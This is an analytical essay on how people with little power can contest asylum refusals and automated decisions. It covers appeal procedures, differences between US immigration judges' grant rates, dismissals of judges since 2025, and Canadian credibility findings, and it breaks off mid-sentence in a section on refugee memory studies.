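# Contestability of AI decisions for people with little power to challenge them: evidence from asylum

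## What it takes to challenge an asylum refusal or an automated decision

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision about them and get it changed if it is wrong. Most people who use the word today write about artificial intelligence, such as software that turns down a loan or stops a welfare payment. Courts and tribunals had to deal with how people can challenge decisions long before software existed, and in asylum they do so under some of the worst conditions. An asylum seeker asks a foreign state for protection from persecution at home. A wrong refusal can lead to prison, torture or death, and the person challenging it may have no lawyer, no money, little of the language and only days to act.

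### Who is a refugee, and who decides

The legal test for who is a refugee comes from a 1951 treaty. *The 1951 Refugee Convention*, a guide from the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), describes a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who cannot get that country's protection or is too afraid to seek it. The treaty excludes people if there is serious reason to suspect them of war crimes, or of grave non-political crimes committed before they arrived. Its central rule, non-refoulement, forbids states from sending refugees back to a place where their life or freedom is under serious threat. Some 149 states have joined the Convention, its 1967 Protocol or both.

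The test for asylum concerns what would happen to the applicant if they were returned. Documents are often scarce, so the decision depends heavily on the credibility finding, the ruling on whether to believe the applicant's account.

In most countries, a government official makes the initial decision on an asylum claim. In Canada, members of an independent board do. In the United States, asylum officers handle claims from people who apply on their own initiative, and immigration judges handle claims from people the government is already trying to remove. Where a country has no fair and efficient system, UNHCR decides claims itself (UNHCR, *Status determination*, 2026).

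How much the first decision-maker hears from the applicant varies and can change quickly. For decades, US asylum officers had to interview everyone who applied to them and elicit all information relevant to the claim, as the civil rights group MALDEF (2026) describes in a comment opposing a July 2026 rule. That rule lets officers skip the interview when they consider someone ineligible and send the case straight to immigration court, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Groups Can't Halt Rule Skipping Asylum Interviews*.

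### Merits appeals, judicial review and permission

In a merits appeal, a decision-maker considers the claim afresh and can replace the first decision. In judicial review, a court checks only whether the decision was lawful or reasonable, and a successful challenger usually gets a new decision from the body that refused the claim.

In Australia, according to the Kaldor Centre Data Lab at the University of New South Wales, the Department of Home Affairs first decided whether to grant an asylum applicant a visa. If it refused, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal reassessed the facts in the official's place and could issue the visa. If the tribunal also refused, the applicant could go to a federal court, but the judge could look only for a serious legal error and could not issue a visa, only send the case back to the tribunal. An applicant whom the tribunal disbelieved for poor but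 lawful reasons therefore had no remedy in court, even if their story was true.

In some systems, a person needs permission (also called leave) before a judge will fully consider their challenge. Judges often decide whether to grant it from the written file, without hearing from the person. An applicant who is denied permission gets no full ruling on whether the original refusal was wrong.

An appeal against a US immigration judge's decision will still be called an appeal, but for many people it will work more like a request for permission to appeal. In February 2026, the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts, issued an interim rule, *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). The rule gave the Board, which hears these appeals, discretion over whether to review their merits, as JURIST's *Justice Department's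 rule on immigration appeals draws due process concerns* reported. In March, a federal judge set aside the part requiring summary dismissals, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations*. The department then published a final rule in November, which takes effect on 17 December. It keeps the interim rule with minor changes, according to its official abstract, reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). Many appeals will end without any review of their merits, according to EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026).

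### Starting a review and winning one

AI researchers disagree about how broadly to define contestability. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submitters had no single view of what contestability is, but they agreed that it exists to protect individuals, and they expected much the same processes for challenging software as for challenging officials. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, prefer to define it more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This definition leaves out too much for asylum, because a refused applicant may have all the right information and still lose by missing a deadline.

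Their contrast between contestability and recourse does apply to asylum. Recourse means accepting the decision as correct and advising the person what to change for next time, such as getting one more internship before applying again. Such advice is little use to an asylum seeker, because her claim rests on things that have already happened to her.

Huang and Grote also separate two standards of evidence. The triggering standard requires evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. The overturn standard requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. Suppose an official refused a claim because the dates did not fit, and a recording shows that the interpreter got the date of an arrest wrong. The recording should be enough to trigger a review, but to overturn the refusal, the applicant still has to show that the account holds up with the right date.

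A legal system can set the standard for reopening a case almost as high as the standard for winning it. In *Matter of M-K-* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals restated the US rule that a finished case can be reopened on new evidence only if the evidence was unavailable before and is likely to change the result. There are reasons to be strict after an appeal, since cases would otherwise never close, but this rule requires applicants to come close to proving their claim before their case can be reopened.

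With software, an explanation of an output can look like evidence against it, so the gap between the standards is easy to overlook. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) studied common explanation methods, including counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have flipped the result. They prove that when such an explanation conflicts with sound human intuition, this shows at most that the model errs somewhere near the person's case, so the decision about that person may still be right.

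They then identify three kinds of evidence that do justify a reversal. The data about the person may be false, the model may have left out a fact that outweighs the rest, or equally good models may give different decisions about the person, which is known as predictive multiplicity. For this last kind, they derive a lower bound on the chance of error. If 70 per cent of the equally good models refuse someone and 30 per cent approve, a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about that person, assuming the data are accurate, because at least 30 per cent of the models are wrong whichever answer is correct.

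All of this has counterparts in asylum. The mistranslated date is false data, and an unread medical report is ignored evidence. Disagreement between models resembles disagreement between judges, who differ widely in US immigration courts. But an applicant can hardly use that disagreement to challenge a refusal, because only one judge decides her case and she cannot ask what the others would have decided.

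### What leaves a person with little power

People with little power here means those who cannot easily understand, pay for or wait out a challenge, and who cannot take their case elsewhere, as a rejected borrower can by trying another bank. For challenges to government software, Lyons and colleagues list obstacles that refugee lawyers would recognise: no notice of the decision, a poor explanation, too little information about how to appeal, cost, time and ignorance of one's rights.

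Asylum applicants face further obstacles. Detention cuts people off from lawyers, relatives and documents, and some give up claims they might have won because waiting for a decision means staying detained. Someone who cannot read the refusal letter has to find a person who can before the deadline. Without a lawyer, an applicant may not know which facts are legally relevant. Huang and Grote make the same point about automated decisions. They compare the person to a patient with headaches who knows her own habits but not which of them matter, and they propose case workers who would ask the right questions.

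Short deadlines make all these difficulties worse. From 17 December 2026, most appeals to the US Board must arrive within 10 days, down from 30 (Cardozo, 2026, *Nueva regla migratoria reduce a 10 días el plazo para apelar decisiones*), though some categories keep the 30 days (The Rio Times, 2026, *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days*). According to the immigration lawyer Lerner (2026, *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17*), the Board has also held that exceptional circumstances cannot extend the new deadline. A person may not even know there is a case to answer. The full Board now lets officials rely on the last address on file when they mail removal notices, overruling a 25-year-old precedent that had protected people who never received one (Law360, *BIA Scraps Precedent Limiting In Absentia Removal Orders*).

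Applicants can also be removed before a ruling if their challenge does not suspend removal, so even those who win may already have been harmed. Ian Seruelo, an immigration lawyer quoted by JURIST, warned that the shorter US deadline could let the government detain and remove people faster.

### Four uses of software

What a person has to contest depends on the job the software does.

An automated system may only sort cases, for instance into a fast track and a slow one, or flag some for closer checks. This sorting can determine how long an applicant has to find evidence, but it looks like office administration and need not appear in the refusal letter. There is usually no separate ruling to appeal against.

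Software may also produce or summarise evidence, for example by translating a document, estimating where a speaker's dialect comes from, or condensing a long interview into a page. The official then reads the output, perhaps instead of the original, and any mistake in it enters the file as if it were fact. To challenge the mistake, the applicant has to know that software produced the output and obtain the original.

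When software recommends an outcome, an official can override the recommendation by choosing a different outcome. The danger is nominal review, in which the official has the formal power to change the result but lacks the information, time, independence or incentive to use it.

Finally, software may make the decision itself, with no human judgment before the result takes effect. Much of the theory concerns this case. Huang and Grote assume full automation because, once a human has the last word, the person challenging the decision must also find out what that human did with the output. An official can misuse a good recommendation or correct a bad one. The explicit European right to contest an automated decision likewise covers decisions made solely by automated means. But asylum authorities generally keep an official's name on the refusal, so most of their software falls outside the case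 that theorists have analysed most fully.

### Asylum as a test bed

UNHCR's *Global Trends Report 2025* (2026) counts 1.7 million substantive decisions on individual claims in 2025, of which 960,400 were rejections. It also counts 540,300 repeat or appeal applications. The grant rate, the share of decided claims in which the applicant gets protection, fell from 55 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025. The fall may be due as much to changes in who applied as to changes in how states decided, a common problem when comparing grant rates.

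In some courts, clerks assign cases to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore receives a similar mix over time, and a large gap between two judges' grant rates must come mostly from differences between the judges. Researchers also have decades of appeal records from several countries. Few companies or agencies that run decision software have published anything comparable.

The main weakness of the evidence is that hardly anyone learns whether an asylum claim was true. Freiesleben and colleagues define a "normatively correct" decision as one that matches the person's true state, which they note decision-makers cannot observe directly. A bank eventually learns whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans, but an asylum authority gets almost no such feedback. Recognised refugees stay, so nobody sees what would have happened if they had returned, and governments seldom track what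 happens to the people they remove.

Researchers use reversals as a proxy for errors, but the two can differ. A tribunal may reverse a refusal that was right when the official made it, because conditions in the home country have since worsened or new documents have arrived. It may also uphold a refusal that was wrong. Applicants with lawyers and strong files are more likely to reach a reviewer, so the reversal rate among reviewed cases cannot simply be applied to everyone who was refused.

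### A yardstick in five steps

Lyons and colleagues broke a contestation procedure into parts, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises: notice of the decision, notice of the right to contest it, an explanation, a way to start a review, and the review itself. A procedure can have every one of these parts and still correct almost nothing. A better measure is the share of wrongly refused people who get the error put right in time, and that share is a product of five probabilities:

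P(corrected, given a wrong refusal) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each probability is conditional on success at every earlier step. p₁ is the chance that the person learns the grounds of the refusal, p₂ that they file in time, p₃ that they are heard, p₄ that the reviewer sees the error, and p₅ that the remedy arrives before removal or other lasting harm. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Invented probability | People still in the process, of 1,000 wrongly refused |
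|---|---|---|
| Learns the grounds | 0.9 | 900 |
| Files in time | 0.4 | 360 |
| Gets heard | 0.3 | 108 |
| Reviewer sees the error | 0.5 | 54 |
| Remedy arrives in time | 0.9 | about 49 |

Multiplying the share of wrongly refused people who file in time, the share of those who get a hearing and the share of errors caught at a hearing gives about 0.05. The reviewer catches half of the errors that reach a hearing, which is respectable, but about 95 per cent of wrongly refused people still don't have their refusal corrected. For every 1,000 people wrongly refused, a perfect reviewer would raise the number of corrections from 49 to 97. Doubling the share who file in time would have the same effect, and hearing everyone who files would raise the number to 162.

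Those last figures assume that the other probabilities stay the same, but they may change. Reviewers with three times the caseload may miss more errors. A permission stage that reliably picked out the strong cases would lower p₃ and raise p₄. A lawyer probably raises several of the five probabilities at once.

A tribunal's published success rate is different again. Suppose that 432 rightly refused people also get a hearing in the invented system, and that all of them lose. The tribunal then allows 54 of 540 appeals, or 10 per cent. From that figure alone, an outsider cannot work out that hearings catch 50 per cent of the errors that reach them, or that 5 per cent of all errors are corrected. The yardstick counts only wrong refusals, so a tribunal that allowed every appeal would score very well on it. A high score is therefore meaningful only if the reviewer can also tell a weak claim from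 a strong one.

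## US immigration courts: how much the outcome depends on the judge

US immigration judges are employees of the Justice Department. They hear asylum claims from people already in removal proceedings and from applicants without lawful status whose claims an asylum officer did not approve. For these applicants, the hearing amounts to an appeal on the merits, and *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) describes it as their last good opportunity to win. For people who first ask for asylum in removal proceedings, it is the only chance to present evidence.

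Court records show how much an applicant's chance of winning depends on which judge hears the case, though they cannot show how many errors a judge catches.

### What random assignment proves

A judge who refuses 90 per cent of claims may be harsh or may have received weak claims. Within a single court, researchers can largely rule out weak claims as the explanation, because administrators assign cases to even out the workload, without regard to merit. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research group that obtains and publishes US court records, compares this to a drug trial. According to its *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016), chance decides which judge an applicant gets, just as it decides which drug a patient gets in a trial.

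TRAC treats 100 decisions per judge as enough for the mix of claims to even out. If 50 judges each decided 100 cases and all had an underlying grant rate of 40 per cent, luck alone would typically put the highest and lowest about 22 percentage points apart. Luck cannot explain the gap in the San Francisco court, where 50 judges made at least 100 decisions each in fiscal years 2019 to 2024 and their denial rates ranged from 1.3 to 91.6 per cent, according to TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024).

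The reasoning fails when judges sit in different courts, because applicants are not assigned to courts at random. They file near where they live, people from one country tend to settle together, and lawyers are easier to find in some cities than in others. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Chinese applicants won 7 per cent of their cases in Atlanta and 76 per cent in Orlando. They knew of no reason why Orlando should attract so many more genuine refugees, but applicants in the two cities may still have differed in ways that affected their chances.

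It can also fail within a single court. Some judges have specialised dockets, and a judge who hears only detained people sees more applicants who have criminal records or could not gather evidence. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues therefore left out the judges at two detention sites. Nationality also matters, because a judge who happens to hear many claims from a dangerous country will grant more claims.

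Legal representation is harder to account for. Random assignment balances representation across judges at first, but lawyers may later turn down clients whose judge is harsh. Going without a lawyer would then be part of the judge's effect on the outcome, and a study that adjusted for representation would understate that effect.

### The size of the gaps

*Refugee Roulette* drew on 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges between January 2000 and August 2004. To deal with nationality, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared judges in the same court on applicants from the same country, leaving out any judge with fewer than 50 such cases. These were the widest gaps in the four largest courts:

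| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate | Court average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 67% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 52% |
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 30% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% |

Judges with extreme grant rates were common in some courts. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues called a judge an outlier if the judge's grant rate differed from the court's average by more than half of that average. Half of the Miami judges in the Colombian comparison were outliers, as were 45 per cent of the Los Angeles judges in the Chinese one. Only 14 per cent of the New York judges in the Albanian comparison were outliers, but this is partly because of the definition. The average grant rate there was 67 per cent, so a judge would have had to grant more than 100 per cent of claims to be an outlier on the high side.

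Gaps this large imply a minimum number of wrong decisions. Suppose that each claim had one right answer and that the same share q of each judge's Colombian applicants in Miami qualified for asylum. A judge who granted asylum to a share r must then have decided at least a share |r − q| of the cases wrongly. For the two judges in the table, these minimums add up to at least 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83, whatever q is. If each heard 100 Colombians, at least 83 of the 200 decisions were therefore wrong. The arithmetic resembles the bound that Freiesleben and colleagues derived for equally good models that disagree. It doesn't show how many of the errors were wrong grants and how many were wrong denials, but if few Colombians qualified, most were wrong grants.

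Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cautioned that a judge far from the average is not necessarily wrong, because the judges who make up the average may be the ones deciding badly.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used regression to estimate how much asylum outcomes depended on the judge. Its report, *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), covered more than 198,000 decisions from October 1994 to April 2007, in 19 courts and for 20 nationalities. GAO held constant the applicant's nationality, the period, representation, dependants, whether the person had applied within a year of arriving and, for people who first claimed asylum in removal proceedings, whether the government had ever detained them. Among people who had first applied to an asylum officer, applicants in 14 of the 19 courts were at least four times more likely to win asylum before the most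 lenient judge than before the harshest. Among people who first claimed asylum in removal proceedings, this was true in 13 of the 19.

"Four times more likely" here refers to odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An applicant with a 20 per cent chance has odds of one to four. Quadrupling those odds raises the chance to 50 per cent, which is two and a half times the original. The difference between odds and chances matters most in New York, where GAO reported that the odds varied by a factor of 420. Unadjusted grant rates there ran from 3 to 93 per cent, so applicants before the most lenient judge were about 31 times as likely to win as those before the harshest. In Denver, the odds before the most lenient of three judges were only about one and a half times those before the harshest.

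GAO could not adjust for the merits of the claims. Judges do not record everything that goes into a credibility finding, such as how the applicant came across while testifying. The regressions alone therefore cannot rule out that some judges received stronger cases. But GAO reported that courts assigned cases largely at random, which makes this unlikely.

A judge's background explains little of the difference in grant rates between judges. In the data Ramji-Nogales and colleagues studied, female judges granted 53.8 per cent of claims and male judges 37.3 per cent. GAO also found a gap between the sexes after adjusting for other factors. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues thought a judge's earlier career also mattered, but GAO found no significant effect from previous government immigration work or from which administration had appointed the judge. An applicant would learn much more from her judge's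 grant rate than from the judge's biography.

### The previous case, and predictions from the judge's name

The same judge can also treat similar claims differently. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied about 150,000 asylum decisions in the order judges made them. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely, as when a roulette player bets on black after several reds. Cases reach a judge in an order that has nothing to do with their strength, so granting one claim should not make a judge more likely to refuse the next. Yet judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant after granting the previous claim. The effect was stronger after longer runs and weaker among experienced judges. Chen and colleagues could not entirely rule out the alternative explanation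 that an ordinary claim looks weak after a strong one.

This effect is tiny compared with the differences between judges, but hardly any appeal could correct it. The judge will give reasons for the refusal that concern the applicant's account, and neither she nor her lawyer is likely to know how the judge's previous case ended, let alone have the thousands of decisions needed to detect the pattern.

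Other researchers have used machine learning to measure how well the outcome can be predicted before anyone testifies. *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017) predicted the result with about 80 per cent accuracy on the day a case opened, using the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?* (Chen and Eagel, 2017) used information available by the date of the decision and classified 82 per cent of cases correctly by 2013. Recent trends in rulings and the judge's characteristics contributed most of that model's predictive power, while information about the case, the court and the news contributed roughly a third.

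Such accuracy figures are limited evidence against the courts. Nationality is a legitimate predictor, because some countries persecute more people than others. High accuracy is also easier to achieve when most cases end the same way. A program that predicted refusal every time would have been right in 94 per cent of the cases decided in June 2026. The case against the courts therefore rests mainly on the comparisons between judges, whose claims are similar because cases were assigned by chance.

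### Telling judges how they compare

If judges do not know that they are outliers, telling them might help. Some evidence suggests that officials can decide more consistently. In one regional asylum office, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that every officer's grant rate for Ethiopians was within 36 percentage points of the 72 per cent average. They thought that training and supervisors' reviews might explain some offices' consistency. But in another office where officers were generally consistent, grant rates for Indians ranged from 3 to 88 per cent, so general training may not settle a disagreement about one country.

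The immigration courts began trying feedback and training in 2006. That July, TRAC published denial rates for individual judges, who had not been able to compare their rates before. In August, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales ordered a review. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the courts, acknowledged a problem but attributed it to a relatively small number of judges. It introduced more training, mentoring and supervision. According to GAO, EOIR looked for judges who might need help by considering unusual grant rates alongside other signs, such as complaints and reversals, but it lacked the statistical expertise to adjust the rates for differences between cases.

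TRAC found that the gaps had narrowed somewhat by 2009, but they later widened. Across 16 courts, the difference between the highest and lowest judges' denial rates was on average 27 per cent larger in fiscal years 2011 to 2016 than in 2008 to 2010. It grew in 12 of the courts, from 32 to 83 percentage points in Newark and from 12 to 38 in Boston, but fell from 64 to 57 in New York. A year later, TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* found little meaningful change in most courts.

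Some of the rise may come from how TRAC measured it. TRAC compared a three-year period with a six-year one, and more judges reach the minimum number of decisions over six years, so an extreme judge is more likely to appear. Still, the rise from 32 to 83 points seems too large to be only an artefact of the measure. There was also no comparison group of courts without the reforms, so the earlier fall may have had other causes.

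The gaps between judges widened even though TRAC kept publishing each judge's rates, so publication alone did not prevent this. If the reforms did work, the training and supervision probably mattered more, and both declined as the backlog grew and managers focused on speed. TRAC suspects that pressure to decide faster widened the gaps, as it has in other administrative courts, but has not established this.

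In Australia, the Kaldor Centre Data Lab proposed a similar remedy in its *Submission to the Attorney-General’s Department responding to the Administrative Review Reform*, written when the government was designing a replacement for the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Data Lab analysed 26,036 protection visa decisions from 2015 to 2022, of which applicants won 12 per cent. Among tribunal members with more than 50 cases, applicants' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. The tribunal did not allocate cases randomly, and some members specialised in particular countries or types of claim, so these raw figures are weaker evidence than the American ones that the outcome depends on the decision-maker. After adjusting for country, representation, the member's experience and the party that appointed the member, the Data Lab still found that 12 of the 38 busiest members differed significantly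 from the average.

The Data Lab proposed giving members their own statistics and letting them explain the figures to the head of their division, because bias that is nearly invisible in one case may show up across hundreds. The Australian Law Reform Commission had already recommended that federal courts develop a policy on such statistics. Justice Derrington, its president at the time, suggested that if a judge had never found for a refugee, the head of court might look at the judge's caseload and appeals, and then ask whether the judge had reflected on their own biases. The Data Lab expected publishing the statistics to work even better than private feedback. The American record gives reason to doubt that, since the widest gaps in TRAC's comparison came after ten years of publication.

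### The bench since 2025

A government could use statistics on individual judges to decide whom to remove, as well as whom to train. In 2025, the Trump administration began replacing much of the immigration bench. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to about 38 per cent of the 735 in post in late 2024. About 5 per cent left each year under Biden. Axios' *Minnesota asylum approvals drop sharply under Trump* (2026) reports 55 firings and 80 retirements in 2025 alone. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 43 per cent had served before Trump returned to office.

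In June 2026, judges denied 94 per cent of asylum claims and granted 5.5 per cent. The grant rate had already fallen from over 50 per cent to 32 per cent under President Biden.

Press reports often give much lower grant rates than TRAC does, mainly because they include more cases in the total. TRAC counts only cases in which a judge ruled on the claim. Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen, in *It’s nearly impossible to get asylum in Chicago immigration court*, also counted claims that judges had declared abandoned, and found a national rate of 2.1 per cent for 2026 up to August. Of 802 cases in their data for one new Chicago judge, the judge had granted 13 claims, denied 212 and ruled 511 abandoned. The judge's grant rate is 1.6 per cent if all the cases are counted, but 5.8 per cent if only those granted or denied are counted.

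Both denominators are valid, but the narrower one measures how applicants fare once a judge rules on their claim, while the broader one also includes people who drop out first. A judge may declare a claim abandoned if the applicant misses a hearing, does not get fingerprinted or does not submit evidence. Some dropouts had weak claims and gave up, but others may have been refugees who never got a ruling on whether they were in danger. Dropouts are becoming more important. The Miami Herald reported that immigrants at the Fort Snelling court in Minnesota abandoned their cases nearly three times as often in 2025 as in 2024.

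New appointments explain only part of the rise in denials, because many judges who were already serving also began denying claims more often. In Chicago, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that judges hired since 2025 had granted 25 of 1,638 claims, and that seven of the ten new judges appeared to have had no earlier practice in immigration law. TRAC followed the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, with a median increase of 28 percentage points.

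The mix of claims changed between 2021 and 2026 and the law became stricter, which may explain some of the change. Eva Saltzman, a Chicago judge whom the department fired in July 2026, told Fitzpatrick and colleagues that Board rulings had narrowed eligibility so much that she had to refuse people who would have qualified a few years earlier. Fear of dismissal is another possible cause. Axios reported that, according to former court employees, the administration pressured judges to order deportations, and former judges who served under both parties told the Miami Herald that their discretion had eroded. The available figures do not separate these causes. They also cover only the judges who kept their posts, who may have been the most willing to change.

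### Consistency, accuracy and the power to dismiss

The government first points to the backlog. Immigration courts completed nearly 974,000 cases of all kinds in fiscal 2026, the most in their history, and have cut the backlog by more than 678,000 cases since January 2025, according to EOIR (2026). EOIR hired more than 300 permanent judges in a single year. About 2.4 million asylum applications were still pending in July, the Justice Department told NPR (*The Trump administration has undercut the U.S. asylum program*, 2026). Long delays hurt refugees, who live in uncertainty for years, and reward people with weak claims, who can stay and often work while they wait.

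The government also objects to how the previous judges decided cases. In an April press release quoted by NPR, it accused "activist judges" of delaying deportations and granting asylum at "sky-high rates". The department says that its judges now hear cases fairly, expeditiously and uniformly. It is reasonable to want uniformity after two decades of evidence that outcomes depended on which judge heard the case. Judges who grant asylum far more often than average may be wrong, as may those who grant it far less often.

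But judges can agree more and still make more errors. For example, suppose two judges each hear 500 claims, including 150 genuine ones. The generous judge grants 200, including all the genuine ones. The strict judge grants 50, all genuine. Together they make 50 wrong grants and 100 wrong refusals. If the government replaces the generous judge with one who decides exactly as the strict judge does, the gap disappears, but wrong refusals rise to 200, bringing total errors from 150 to 200.

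Now suppose that only 50 of each judge's claims are genuine, and both judges grant all of them. The generous judge still grants 200 and the strict one 50, so the published grant rates are unchanged. This time, replacing the generous judge eliminates 150 wrong grants and creates no wrong refusals. Neither the government nor its critics can tell from grant rates alone which of these situations they are in. A wide gap proves that some judges are making many mistakes, but judges with similar grant rates could be making any number of mistakes.

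Having independent reviewers rehear a random sample of claims, without knowing the first result, would be a better way to find out. The administration has instead relied on its power over appointments and dismissals. The president cannot fire federal judges, but he can remove immigration judges, and has removed some with high grant rates, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. In Chicago, a court of about 20 judges, at least six say they lost their jobs without explanation. Saltzman, a judge since 2016 with positive performance reviews, learned of her dismissal from a short email that arrived while she was hearing cases. The department declined to discuss personnel matters with Fitzpatrick and colleagues.

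The way the government dismissed judges weakens the check that the remaining judges provide, even though some of those dismissed may have been bad at the job. The government has publicly named high grant rates as a fault, so a judge who grants many claims now has reason to fear for her post. She runs little risk if she wrongly refuses a claim, since hardly anyone finds out what happens to the people the government removes. Judges still hear applicants in person and have the formal power to correct an asylum officer's mistakes, but they now have a personal reason not to find any.

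## Credibility findings in Canada and machine evidence in Germany

An applicant has to challenge the reasons for her own refusal, because she cannot appeal against her judge's grant rate. Often the main reason is that the decision-maker thought she was lying. *Investigating deception findings in Canadian refugee status rejections* (Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie, 2025) reports that disbelief was the only ground for 217 of the 303 Canadian refusals in an earlier sample. In Germany, officials also use software to check the applicant's stated origin.

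### How officials conclude that someone is lying

Officials test an account partly by comparing what the applicant said on the form, at the interview, at the hearing and to doctors, and they treat differences as signs of invention. Looking for contradictions was the most common rule of thumb among Swedish migration officials, according to Herlihy and Turner's *Untested assumptions* (2015). Officials are also suspicious of facts that first come up late in the process, because they expect people to mention the worst events at the start.

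Officials also ask whether the story is plausible. They may doubt a man who stayed at home for months after a death threat, or who passed through a safe country without claiming asylum there. They may hold it against an applicant that she has no supporting documents or that her documents look forged. They may also rely on demeanour, such as hesitation or averted eyes.

Most of these tests have some basis, since liars do contradict themselves and an official who ignored every contradiction would have little else to judge by. But truthful people also contradict themselves, delay and leave things out.

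Demeanour is the weakest test. In the Kaldor Centre's *5 questions: Hilary Evans Cameron* (2019), the legal scholar, who used to represent refugee claimants, says hundreds of studies have found that people who judge honesty by demeanour are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Veteran detectives do no better. Truthful claimants may also show the nervousness and mental effort that are supposed to reveal a liar. Someone who really fears being sent home may be more nervous than someone who does not, and describing one's own torture may take more effort than reciting an invented story.

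Late disclosure often has an innocent explanation too. *Refugee blues*, a review of research on refugees' mental health, describes a study by Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin of interviews at the UK Home Office. People who had experienced sexual violence reported more difficulty disclosing personal information and were more likely to dissociate during the interview. The Helen Bamber Foundation (2022), a British charity that works with survivors of trafficking and torture, found that some people kept quiet because they feared their traffickers or suspected British officials were colluding with the state they had fled. Others did not realise a fact was relevant, or mentioned it only when an interviewer asked directly.

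### What adjudicators wrote in Canadian refusals

Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie set out to measure which of these grounds matter most. They separated the legal inference from the psychological assumption behind it. Suppose a man first says that the police held him for three weeks and later says four, and the adjudicator concludes from the discrepancy that he invented the detention. That inference depends on the assumption that a truthful person would give the same figure each time.

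One study analysed 120 refusals from 2019 by 78 adjudicators at Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board. In 89 of these, the adjudicator had found that the claimant was lying about some aspect of the danger. Law students recorded the inferences in those 89 decisions, and psychology students recorded the assumptions. Three refugee lawyers then judged how much easier each refusal would be to overturn in court without one kind of inference.

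| What the adjudicator cited | Decisions, of 89 | Decisions in which it was arguably enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 78 | 32 |
| Supporting evidence that proved little | 60 | 4 |
| Something else illogical or unlikely | 35 | 3 |
| Lack of supporting evidence | 34 | 2 |
| Implausible response to danger | 34 | 6 |
| Previous deception | 33 | 1 |
| Manner or quality of testimony | 25 | 2 |
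| Lack of expected knowledge | 18 | 1 |

On average, adjudicators cited nearly four of the study's main categories per decision. A claimant who shows that one inference is unreasonable may therefore still lose on the others.

The second row of the table includes forged documents, but more often adjudicators discounted genuine-looking evidence because they already disbelieved the claimant. An adjudicator might decide that an assault never happened, then give little weight to a letter from the claimant's mother because she had only heard about the assault from her child. Canadian law usually requires adjudicators to explain why such evidence does not change their minds, which may be why this ground is so common. Gathering more evidence may therefore not help a claimant once the adjudicator has stopped believing her.

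The most common assumptions were about what claimants know and understand. In 60 of the 89 decisions, the adjudicator's reasoning depended on the assumption that people can explain their own memory, motives and behaviour, and in 53 on the assumption that people know what matters for an asylum claim. Evans Cameron and colleagues trace the first assumption to a safeguard that requires Canadian adjudicators to let claimants respond to serious doubts about their credibility. Adjudicators therefore ask a claimant why she left out an arrest last time, or why she waited so long to flee. She may be truthful and still not know. Psychologists have found that people asked to justify their decisions often give demonstrably false explanations, because much of the thinking behind a decision is unconscious. If the claimant answers "I must have been confused", she has used her right to reply, and the adjudicator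 may count the answer against her.

Studies of decisions in the UK, Australia and Finland had found similar assumptions, although Finnish officials seldom relied on ideas about how people ought to behave in danger. How often adjudicators use a given ground also varies between samples. In *Risk and the Reasonable Refugee*, Evans Cameron found that 63 per cent of negative credibility conclusions in the earlier set of 303 Canadian refusals cited the claimant's response to danger, compared with 38 per cent in the later study.

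The 2025 study covers only refusals, so it does not show how often adjudicators overlooked the same inconsistencies in claims they accepted. It also cannot show how many of the 89 claimants were telling the truth. It covers only written reasons, and an adjudicator may write down a reason that is easier to defend than the real one.

### How truthful refugees remember

The assumption about consistency can be tested on people who have no reason to lie. In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) interviewed 27 Kosovan and 12 Bosnian refugees twice, 3 to 32 weeks apart. The UK had admitted all of them under group programmes, so none had needed to tell their story to get protection. Each person described one traumatic and one non-traumatic event, answered 15 set questions about each, and rated every detail as central or peripheral. The researcher asked the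 same questions at the second interview.

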